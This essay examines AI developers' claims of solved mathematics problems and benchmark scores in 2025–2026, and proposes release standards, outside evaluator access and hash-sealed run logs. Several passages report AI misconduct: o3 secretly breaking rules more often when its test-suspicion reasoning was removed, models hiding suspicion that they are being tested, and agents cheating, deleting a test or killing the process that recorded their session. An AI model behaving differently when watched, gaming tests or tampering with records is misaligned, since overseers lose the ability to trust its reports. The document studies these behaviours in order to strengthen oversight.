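In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven more. Other researchers at the company repeated the claim. According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom, who has a website on Erdős problems, objected right away and called the posts "a dramatic misinterpretation". He marks a problem as open on the site when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared.

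The system had "found solutions" only in the sense of locating ones already published, so the claim that the problems were "previously unsolved" was false. It took somebody who knew what "open" meant on that website to catch the error, because checking the proofs line by line would not have exposed it.

The accurate version of the claim was still worth announcing. Relevant papers can be hard to find when fields use different terms for the same thing, and Terence Tao considered this kind of literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But the accurate claim was much weaker evidence of GPT-5's ability to do research.

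The episode was also a poor guide to whether OpenAI's models would soon solve open problems. Seven months later, in May, OpenAI refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which really was open.

### Two scores on one benchmark

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the benchmark has become too easy to measure further progress. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, like small video games without instructions, whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026.

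The foundation published two scores for Astra on launch day, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. A long game can produce more text than fits, so the harness, the software that runs the model, has to select what to keep, shorten or drop. If a model discovers in the first few moves that red tiles are deadly, and the harness later drops those moves without keeping a good summary, the model may have to learn this again. Two harnesses can therefore get very different scores from the same model.

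Astra scored 62.7% in software that favours no particular developer, and the foundation treats this as the figure to use when comparing models. The 99.9% score is for Astra combined with software that its own developer designed. A customer who will use that software may reasonably care more about the higher score. But comparing it with a competitor's score from the standard harness would attribute to Astra a result that is partly due to the software, and the competitor's model might also improve with software designed for it.

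OpenAI's word "saturates" fits only the higher score. Someone who read only the headline would not have known that the result depended on the harness, although the foundation made this easy to find out by publishing both scores. Both are far above the 0.5% of six months earlier, so the broader claim of rapid progress holds in either case.

### A proof that only the reviewers could read

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced three results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It handled each result differently, on the advice of outside experts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company published a proof about how waves spread and left mathematicians to explain it. It also published a computer science proof, which a group of experts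 would explain. It left the release of the physics proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private at first.

The physics result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954 and describes three of the four fundamental forces. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), on the physics blog 4gravitons, explains that physicists use the theory with well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had shown rigorously that the exact theory makes sense. Showing that it *exists* means constructing it without approximations and proving that it satisfies suitable axioms. OpenAI claimed to have done this, which is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. It did not claim the second half, which is to prove that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

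OpenAI's model had produced a written proof by 9 September, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October. The company then approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and Gross chose the other four reviewers. They included Arthur Jaffe, a major figure in making such theories rigorous, and Michael Douglas, who had followed progress on the problem for twenty years. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, OpenAI's principles for such review groups were that the work would be voluntary and unpaid and that members could publish their own conclusions.

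The committee started with the Lean code. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the code's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. Mathematicians were pressing for publication by then. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee hoped to release the code the following week, but that the 1,147 pages of written proof would have to wait.

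On 10 November the five physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. They had confirmed that the formal statement matched the existence problem, but Mint reported that they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They therefore accepted the theorem without vouching for the explanation. Mathematicians had accepted the Navier–Stokes result on roughly the same basis two months earlier.

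On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the check had found problems. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A construction can start from the right ingredients and still produce a different theory, such as one whose particles never interact. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies the axioms could be true of that theory too. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on.

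Much of that earlier work was by Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the main techniques in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the prize problem, said in the Mint article that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had "no obvious showstoppers". He thought ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone", though he doubted it would change how physicists work. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off, because no comparable groundwork exists for it.

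### Did OpenAI prove what it announced?

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the kind of existence OpenAI proved doesn't count towards the prize problem.

The usual way to construct the theory is to replace continuous space and time with a grid, on which everything is well defined, and then make the grid ever finer and larger. A *compactness* argument can then provide a limiting theory. Similarly, from any endless list of numbers between −1 and 1, one can pick out an endless list that settles towards one value. In the list 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the odd-numbered entries settle at 1 and the even-numbered entries at −1. The argument guarantees that a limit exists, but doesn't show what it is, whether it is the only one, or what properties it has.

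Jaffe and Witten wrote in the official description of the prize problem that they "specifically exclude" this weak kind of existence unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit says OpenAI proved this kind of existence, without a mass gap or anything comparable. He therefore considers it "extremely misleading" that OpenAI called the result part of the prize problem.

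Woit objects to OpenAI's description of the theorem, not to the theorem itself. OpenAI's own paper gives him some support, since it acknowledges, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, that the work proves neither a mass gap nor the uniqueness of the limit. But Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion, was one of the five who accepted the result. Whether Woit is right seems to depend on how many properties of the limit the committee's stronger tests establish, and specialists in this small field will have to decide whether those properties are enough. The October announcement didn't explain what OpenAI meant by "existence", so its readers could not have asked this question.

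Later reactions have not settled the matter. According to the headline of the Head Topics article, leading South African physicists reject the claim, but the article names only one who doubts its validity, George Ellis, and doesn't give his reasons. The others mostly discuss whether AI will soon reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, which is a different problem. One of them, Vishnu Jejjala, thought the proof showed that language models can carry out long technical arguments when given a fixed target and clear criteria.

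### Was it right to hold the proof back?

Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone who sent them an important claim, and they had concluded from the weak theorem and missing credits that a check before release is valuable. They compared the delay to the few days a preprint site holds a new paper while moderators look at it.

The comparison with a preprint site is imperfect because the site holds back the whole paper, including its title, so nobody hears the claim during the hold. OpenAI had already announced that it had a proof. Outsiders couldn't check the theorem for fifteen days, and they couldn't read the argument for a month. A hold makes more sense if the developer also delays the announcement.

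The delay may not have protected much. Woit notes that within hours of the Lean release, other groups were using AI agents to produce their own written explanations from the code. On 25 November the committee released everything it had and marked the unassessed parts. It still favoured a short, fixed hold, but conceded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't set it.

### The record from October 2025 to November 2026

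Several of the largest claims are too recent to judge. The computer science result of 26 October concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple conditions can all hold at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for n unknowns, every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above 1. OpenAI says this is false, meaning that however close c is to 1, some method always takes fewer than cⁿ steps. This wouldn't make the problem easy, because a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but still be far too slow to show that P equals NP.

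OpenAI released the manuscript and the Lean code together. A day later, Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reported that independent examination was under way. On 7 November, experts had yet to give a verdict, according to the headline of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). About a month later, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still called the result a claim. Anthropic has also announced a fast 3-SAT method. A second proof makes an error less likely to the extent that the two companies worked independently.

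On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant posed it in 1979 as a version of the P versus NP question for algebraic formulas. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, three separately written checking programs have accepted Anthropic's formal proof, but there is no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

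A day later OpenAI published a paper on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. The announcement left out a second major result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes how two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it in the middle of the argument. If the result is correct, any circuit that detects duplicates in a list needs a number of logic gates that grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been trying to prove such a bound since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on OpenAI's team had seen the result's importance, and the Lean proof does not fully cover it.

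The table lists these and other prominent announcements. The order of events in the Navier–Stokes row comes from The Next Web, which reported that OpenAI described the result on a press call before it had published the proof.

| Claim | Evidence released that day | Outside check | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Posts on X | Bloom | Withdrawn, because the solutions were already in print |
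| February 2026: at least six of OpenAI's ten First Proof answers are probably right | Ten written attempts | The organisers and other mathematicians | OpenAI lowered the count to five |
| May 2026: OpenAI refuted the unit-distance conjecture | Written proof | Mathematicians read it before release | Accepted, and now also has a formal proof |
| May 2026: Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems | Paper on its Lean proofs | Adamczewski and Bloom | Four problems clearly resolved |
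| August 2026: ten results from an internal version of Astra | Manuscripts, with arguments formalised in Lean | Public models reportedly proved one again | Supported by the Lean proofs |
| September 2026: Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | Two scores | The ARC Prize Foundation ran the tests | True only with OpenAI's context management |
| September 2026: smooth Navier–Stokes motion can break down | Press call, followed by a paper and Lean code | Mathematicians ran the code and compared it with the paper | Theorem widely accepted, credit disputed |
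| September 2026: Claude discovered an enzyme system | Technical report | Specialists, through the press | Another group says it found the system first |
| 6 October 2026: 722 mathematical manuscripts | The manuscripts, with Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Scattered readers | Three withdrawn and 14 revised in the first days |
| 26 October 2026: the ETH is false | Manuscript and Lean code | A group of invited experts | Awaiting a verdict |
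| 26 October 2026: Yang–Mills theory exists | None | Five invited physicists | Formal theorem accepted, its significance disputed |
| 23 November 2026: VP ≠ VNP | Papers and Lean code from two companies | Three checking programs, for Anthropic's proof | No documented human review |
| 24 November 2026: the exact exponent for matrix multiplication is 2.25 | Paper, with Lean code for part of it | Two researchers studied part of the argument | Awaiting a verdict |

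Several large claims have so far held up, including the unit-distance result, the Navier–Stokes theorem and the formal theorem about Yang–Mills. A year earlier, few people would have expected any of them from an AI system. But the table does not give a reliable success rate, because developers chose what to announce and the press chose what to cover. Eight of the thirteen rows also date from September 2026 or later, so people have had little time to find errors in them.

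The mathematics has generally been more accurate than the descriptions of it. Most of the corrections concern whether a result was new, how many problems it settled, who deserved credit or what the headline implied. A proof assistant can't check any of these. OpenAI's good record with theorems is therefore a stronger reason to believe its next theorem than to believe what it says about the theorem's importance.

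An example with invented numbers shows how a developer's track record combines with the evidence for a new claim. Suppose 70% of the developer's major claims have held up. Suppose also that half of its true claims, but only one in fifty of its false ones, come with a Lean proof that outside experts have confirmed matches the claim. A new claim with such a proof is then about 98% likely to be true. If only 40% of the developer's claims had held up, the figure would still be about 94%.

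Now suppose the developer releases no evidence for 10% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones. A claim without evidence is then about 37% likely to be true if the developer has the better record, and 14% if it has the worse one. The record matters a good deal here because the reader has little other information. People who believed the Yang–Mills claim on 26 October were mostly relying on OpenAI's success with Navier–Stokes.

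### Incentives and timing

Mathematicians had complained about such announcements before the biggest ones appeared. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which sixteen researchers spent eight months drafting, came out in June 2026 with more than 150 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It warns that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. It also objects that they release results "on market timelines" and present success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning.

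Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write it, described the main companies as competing "to the death" and using mathematics to attract investment. Anthropic and the owner of xAI were moving towards stock market listings at the time, and observers believed OpenAI would soon follow.

According to The Indian Express, the declaration also criticises announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. It calls on mathematical organisations to prepare to step in when someone claims a major result by unconventional means. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, added that wrong drafts are easy to produce and that their errors spread when others build on them.

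In their joint statement that September, the Fields medallists wrote that solving problems is a proxy for understanding. If so, a company that competes to announce solved problems is competing on the proxy rather than on understanding. It has a reason to publish a bare proof immediately and little incentive to spend three months making it readable.

Events since June have supported the more specific of these criticisms. OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes result to reporters before it published the proof, and reviewers it had invited found the credits in the Yang–Mills material inadequate. But a government that took "don't believe the hype" as a general rule would have been badly wrong about Navier–Stokes.

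The case for announcing early is that the public needs to know how fast AI is progressing. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was not for sale, so outsiders could learn what it could do only from OpenAI. If the company had waited for journals to review its proofs, governments might have spent a year or more planning for systems much weaker than the ones that existed. Early announcements also help researchers. Hundreds of papers rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and someone about to spend a year on another one would want to know about a possible refutation before starting. OpenAI has said that it won't seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, which removes one motive for rushing, though not the commercial one.

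This is a good argument for announcing early with evidence, but a much weaker one when the evidence stays private, because a false claim misleads the public about the pace of progress. Readers who believed the Erdős posts in October 2025 would have thought that AI systems were solving decades-old problems by the dozen. Early notice of progress should also include the number of attempts and the cost. The Yang–Mills notice wasn't especially early either, since OpenAI had the written proof for nearly seven weeks before it told the public.

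### A checklist for readers

1. What did the developer claim? It helps to write the claim down in one plain sentence and look hard at the words that could mean two things, such as "found", "saturates", "exists" or "part of".

2. What can anyone check today? A Lean proof with a readable statement is the best case, and a written proof or a dataset is still useful. If the developer has released only a description, the reader can do little except note the date on which it promises more. For a benchmark score, the harness and the number of attempts should be public.

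3. Who has checked it, and who chose them? Bloom, who corrected the Erdős claim, needed no invitation. The Yang–Mills reviewers were eminent and found real faults, but OpenAI chose their chairman and for two weeks nobody else could test their judgement. Endorsements in the announcement itself deserve less weight. When OpenAI announced a physics result from GPT-5.2, it printed praise from physicists, one of whom called the work "journal-level research". Readers couldn't know whether the company had also asked anyone who was less impressed.

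4. What is missing? On 26 October the Yang–Mills announcement lacked the proof, an expert's comparison of the formal statement with the claim, the number of failed attempts, the cost and a list of what the staff did. A month later the proof was public, but OpenAI had still said little about how its model found it.

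## What can outsiders be given short of full publication?

A developer that won't publish an agent's reasoning can still release basic facts about each run, show the full record to a few people in confidence, let outsiders run their own tests, or seal the record for a later audit. These arrangements help check different claims: that a result is correct, that the system can repeat it, that the system did the work itself, that the result is new, or that the system behaved acceptably.

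### A standard for releases

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it didn't yet say which ones. It also said it was working with the new group named in the title, AGMAI. OpenAI had approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. The nine mathematicians and physicists take no payment and have no say in any company's decisions.

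AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual preprint, peer review and talks. It has a longer list of recommendations for papers that nobody understands yet. OpenAI's October release, a week later, can be compared with that list.

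| What the group asked for | What OpenAI released on 6 October | Claim it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | No name, only "an internal frontier model" | Success rate |
| Prompts | None | The system's own work |
| Chain of thought, which may be summarised | Abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 families of results | The system's own work, conduct |
| Time taken | No times for individual problems | Success rate |
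| Estimated cost of computing | An average, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Success rate |
| A formal proof where possible, or a clear statement of its status | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Correctness |
| Number of comparable problems tried and failed, and how the lab chose them | A total of about 4,000 problems, from an internal evaluation | Success rate |
| A thorough search for related work, with citations | Papers with citations, and a promise of better ones next time | Novelty |
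| A scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions public | Correctness |

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI ignored advice to publish its prompts and compute times. Prompts are short, and one that merely states a problem gives little away to a competitor, so leaving them out is hard to justify. The prompts matter because OpenAI said that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, which could be true whether the prompt only said "prove this conjecture" or also suggested a method.

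The total of 4,000 problems is useful, but the group asked for failures on problems of *comparable* difficulty, because an overall success rate doesn't show how the model did on harder problems. If each family of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000. But if half of them were obscure and half were famous, and the model solved 350 of the obscure ones and 22 of the famous ones, its success rates would be 17.5% and 1.1%. According to International Business Times, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved other problems.

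The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the ten reasoning summaries as abridged. They cover less than 3% of the families and may not be typical unless OpenAI picked them at random.

Some of the recommendations address problems that arose with the Navier–Stokes proof. The group wants labs to supply a file for comparator, the tool that checks a Lean proof against a separately stated theorem. It also suggests machine-readable links between the written paper and the formal proof, which would make it easier to find where the two differ. It strongly encourages labs to release the model's first output as it was before anyone cleaned it up.

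None of this is binding. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer, a member of the group, wrote that labs can ignore the group and that it would be naive to think they won't try to spin its advice. His worry was reasonable, although the first confusion came from the press. Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed OpenAI's October results, but the group itself stressed that its involvement did not validate them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

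Journals have more power over ordinary researchers, because they can reject a paper. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed accounts of how researchers used AI. In the account for his own essay, he says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped him find and check facts, recall words and assemble the bibliography, but that he wrote all the text. Such a rule would have little effect on a company that publishes in its own repository and doesn't want academic credit. A repository run by mathematicians could set the same requirement, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the community build one.

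### Who sees the results first?

The group's main, more basic objection is to labs testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, and it asks them to stop. If labs do it anyway, the group wants them to release significant results as soon as possible and fund the work of understanding them without directing it. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money. These principles seem to count against letting a few chosen experts see a result first, as OpenAI did a month later with its Yang–Mills proof.

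The mathematician Terence Tao raised a similar concern about Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). He said the company pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions, and so chooses who writes the paper. An expert who sees a proof weeks before everyone else can also get a head start on follow-up work.

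The mathematician Capucci (2026) summarises the later part of the recommendations as saying that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Access would help evaluators too. But if labs followed the request to stop testing unreleased models on open problems, the public would know less about what the next model can do, because open problems are among the few tests hard enough for these models. OpenAI says it expanded these evaluations because its model had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks.

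### Showing the record in confidence

A developer can give outside evaluators private access to material it won't publish, and they can report their conclusions. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute have all read raw reasoning from OpenAI's models this way. Private access is the best arrangement for judging an agent's conduct. It could also help establish how much assistance the agent had, if the evaluators see the prompts and action logs.

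Evaluators want more than access to the reasoning, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by Apollo Research and the research institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised the rate at which it secretly broke rules from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning would have shown how often o3 mentioned a test, but the researchers had to edit it to find out that these mentions changed the model's behaviour.

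A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, which examined the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. The activations showed signs of unwritten suspicion in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote about its suspicion in only 0.8%. Another Anthropic method found such signs 16% of the time, so the estimate depends heavily on how and where one looks.

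Apollo Research therefore asks developers for at least these things:

- the raw chain of thought
- the ability to train the model further, to see what the training brings out
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training has suppressed
- the activations
- the means to turn down the model's internal signals that it is being tested, if the developer's own staff have this

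Apollo Research proposes, as a general rule, that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo earns its income from such evaluations, so it has an interest in this rule, but the o3 experiment is a good argument for it. To protect trade secrets, Apollo suggests having evaluators work in isolated environments, and it leaves the technical details to future research.

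### From pledge to contract

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), they promised to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether their internal controls are effective.

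Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the terms. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic's staff may share nearly everything with them except user data, legal matters and the design of the models. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to black out information in categories defined in advance.

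Some of those exceptions cover information that readers of this year's announcements would want. A change in a model's design could make its reasoning harder to read. Without user data, METR probably can't settle whether a biologist's unpublished drafts influenced Claude's enzyme discovery. Besides, METR's job at Anthropic is to assess risks, not to check whether a particular scientific result was the model's own work.

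OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo Research's agreement, for example, covers six people for four months. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this is a pilot for something larger. By December both companies had agreements with outside evaluators, but only Anthropic's came close to the employee-like access both had promised.

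### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, which leaves open who will pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), critics compare the current arrangement to letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's approval.

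Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse the audit. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The terms, which came out a month after he wrote this, give METR more freedom to publish but not a regulator's authority. Still, METR refused to endorse any of its own three estimates in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that an evaluator with these ties can publish an inconvenient finding.

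Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them, because an outsider may not know which records exist. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October. It accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside evaluation group, without following the proper procedures (Mediafax, *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this and said that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who fear for their jobs will probably volunteer less information.

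Who picks the material matters a great deal. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 runs, and the agent cheated in 20 of them. An evaluator who chooses 100 records at random has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the developer chooses the 100, the evaluator may see none, and even an honest report on those records would miss the cheating.

When an evaluator reports finding nothing wrong, readers need to know what access the evaluator had to interpret that result, and this information is often missing. In a July 2026 discussion under *Model access for third parties*, a commenter from METR said they knew of no public statement by METR about its levels of access, except for the models whose evaluations it had published.

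### Tests that need no trace

An evaluator can avoid much of this dependence by designing the test herself. If she keeps the problems secret until the run, the system can't have memorised the answers. First Proof did this. OpenAI, other researchers and amateurs all attempted the problems in its first round (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Operators could have helped their systems reach correct solutions, so the round was better evidence that the solutions were correct than that the systems had found them on their own. The organisers removed that doubt in the second round by running the systems themselves.

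A secret problem also tends to stop being secret once it is used, because the evaluator has to send it to the developer to test a model that runs on the developer's computers. She therefore needs new problems for each test, or a promise that the developer won't keep the ones she sends. Funding can also raise doubts about a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent benchmark, and that this became public only after OpenAI's model achieved a record score on it.

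The rules should also be public before the first run. For the weather agent, an evaluator might announce that it will get one ten-hour run on each of thirty unfamiliar programs. It would pass on each program that it makes at least twice as fast with identical output. The evaluator would also say how she will count crashes and cheating. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. Fixing the rule in advance prevents anyone from choosing the most flattering estimate afterwards, though the rule may still be the wrong one.

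If a model is on sale, an evaluator can run it without asking for permission. This also gives her the action log, so ordinary paid access provides surprisingly good evidence about conduct as well as success rates. Its main weakness is that the public version may refuse tasks that an unrestricted version would carry out. The METR commenter said that always being subject to Claude Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well AI can do AI research.

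Many of 2026's largest claims concern unreleased models. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat the claims about single agents solving problems in one go as unverified until OpenAI releases its model and others replicate the results. A later release may not settle the matter, because the released model may not be the one that produced the results. The Decoder notes that the final version of o3 did worse on the ARC-AGI benchmark than the preview the ARC Prize Foundation had tested earlier.

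A repeat can also fail even if the developer reported everything honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 4,000 problems and tries each one once. It will solve about 400. If an evaluator then gives it those 400 again, it will solve only about 40, because most of the first successes were luck. A model that solves 380 of them again can solve those particular problems reliably. Readers would learn much more about the system from either result than from the original 400 solutions. The evaluator has to cut off internet access and use a version of the model trained before the solutions came out, or the model could look them up or remember them.

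Only researchers with access to the models can make such repeats. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that gives some researchers the use of their models. At a Royal Society meeting, Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out that no institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply, and that the same is true of most countries. Martin Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute contrasted this with the particle collider at CERN, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who gets access. He asked, in effect, why the companies should decide. *Getting Access*, a blog post that relies partly on hearsay, says that a small group of American physicists was arranging preferred access for itself. An evaluator who relies on such favours may hesitate to publish a result that the developer dislikes.

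### Sealing the record

A developer can also commit to a record without showing it to anyone. It can do this with a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the file's contents to competitors.

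Suppose the weather service's supplier wants to seal the log of its two-day run. It cuts the log into eight six-hour pieces and adds random characters to each, so that nobody can guess what a short piece says and check the guess against its fingerprint. It computes a fingerprint of each piece, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair, repeating this until one fingerprint covers all eight pieces. It publishes only that last fingerprint, on the day the run ends, somewhere it can't change the date.

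Six months later, an auditor wants to see the third piece, which covers the time when the agent deleted the test. The supplier gives her that piece and three fingerprints: those of piece 4, of pieces 1–2 and of pieces 5–8. She then does this:

1. She computes the fingerprint of piece 3 herself.
2. She combines it with the one for piece 4, which gives the fingerprint of pieces 3–4.
3. She combines that with the one for pieces 1–2, which gives the fingerprint of pieces 1–4.
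4. She combines that with the one for pieces 5–8 and compares the result with what the supplier published.

If the supplier has removed the deletion from the record in the meantime, the two fingerprints won't match. The outsider can check six hours of activity this way without seeing the other seven pieces. The method works just as well for huge records. To let an outsider check one of the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI would have to hand over that message and at most 22 fingerprints.

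The match shows that nobody altered the piece after the supplier published the fingerprint. It doesn't show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with. The supplier could have deleted embarrassing lines before fingerprinting the log, or made eighty runs and fingerprinted only the successful one. The agent itself may have interfered, like the one that killed the process recording its session. The log may also contain a misleading explanation, and the fingerprint would still match.

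Some of these gaps are fairly easy to narrow. If the supplier publishes a fingerprint every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite an entry. If it has to register a numbered entry for each run before starting it, outsiders can count the runs and ask about those it never opened. An outside company could run the computers and keep the log, though the supplier might still make unregistered runs elsewhere. The auditor, not the supplier, should choose which pieces to open, and only after the supplier has sealed them.

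With these additions, sealed records would support claims about success rates, outside help and conduct. They could also help with disputes over who had an idea first. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a fingerprint of their Euler proof on 22 August, they could later have shown that they had the proof by then, without revealing it at the time. A fingerprint of OpenAI's prompts could have shown when its staff began to favour an outside force. Neither fingerprint would show whether one side had seen the other's work.

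The technique is standard in computing, but its use for AI agents' research runs still seems to be mostly an idea. *Safety cases we can check together* (August 2026) makes a related proposal for tests of AI systems that the public could replay without the developer releasing the system. Its author had been helping SpaceXAI publish a recommendation engine. Releasing the trained weights alone could have made fraud easier and wouldn't have shown which system was in use. A fingerprint of the deployed system would partly solve the second problem.

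### Is there a legal right to see the records?

No law in force in late 2026 seems to give independent evaluators a general right to see an agent's reasoning or action log. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice adds detail. According to Apollo Research, the code counts the chain of thought, and where appropriate the activations, as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators. Apollo Research wants guidelines on what outside evaluators should get. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, but an audit requirement gives access to the auditor, not to a mathematician who doubts an announcement and wants to read the prompts.
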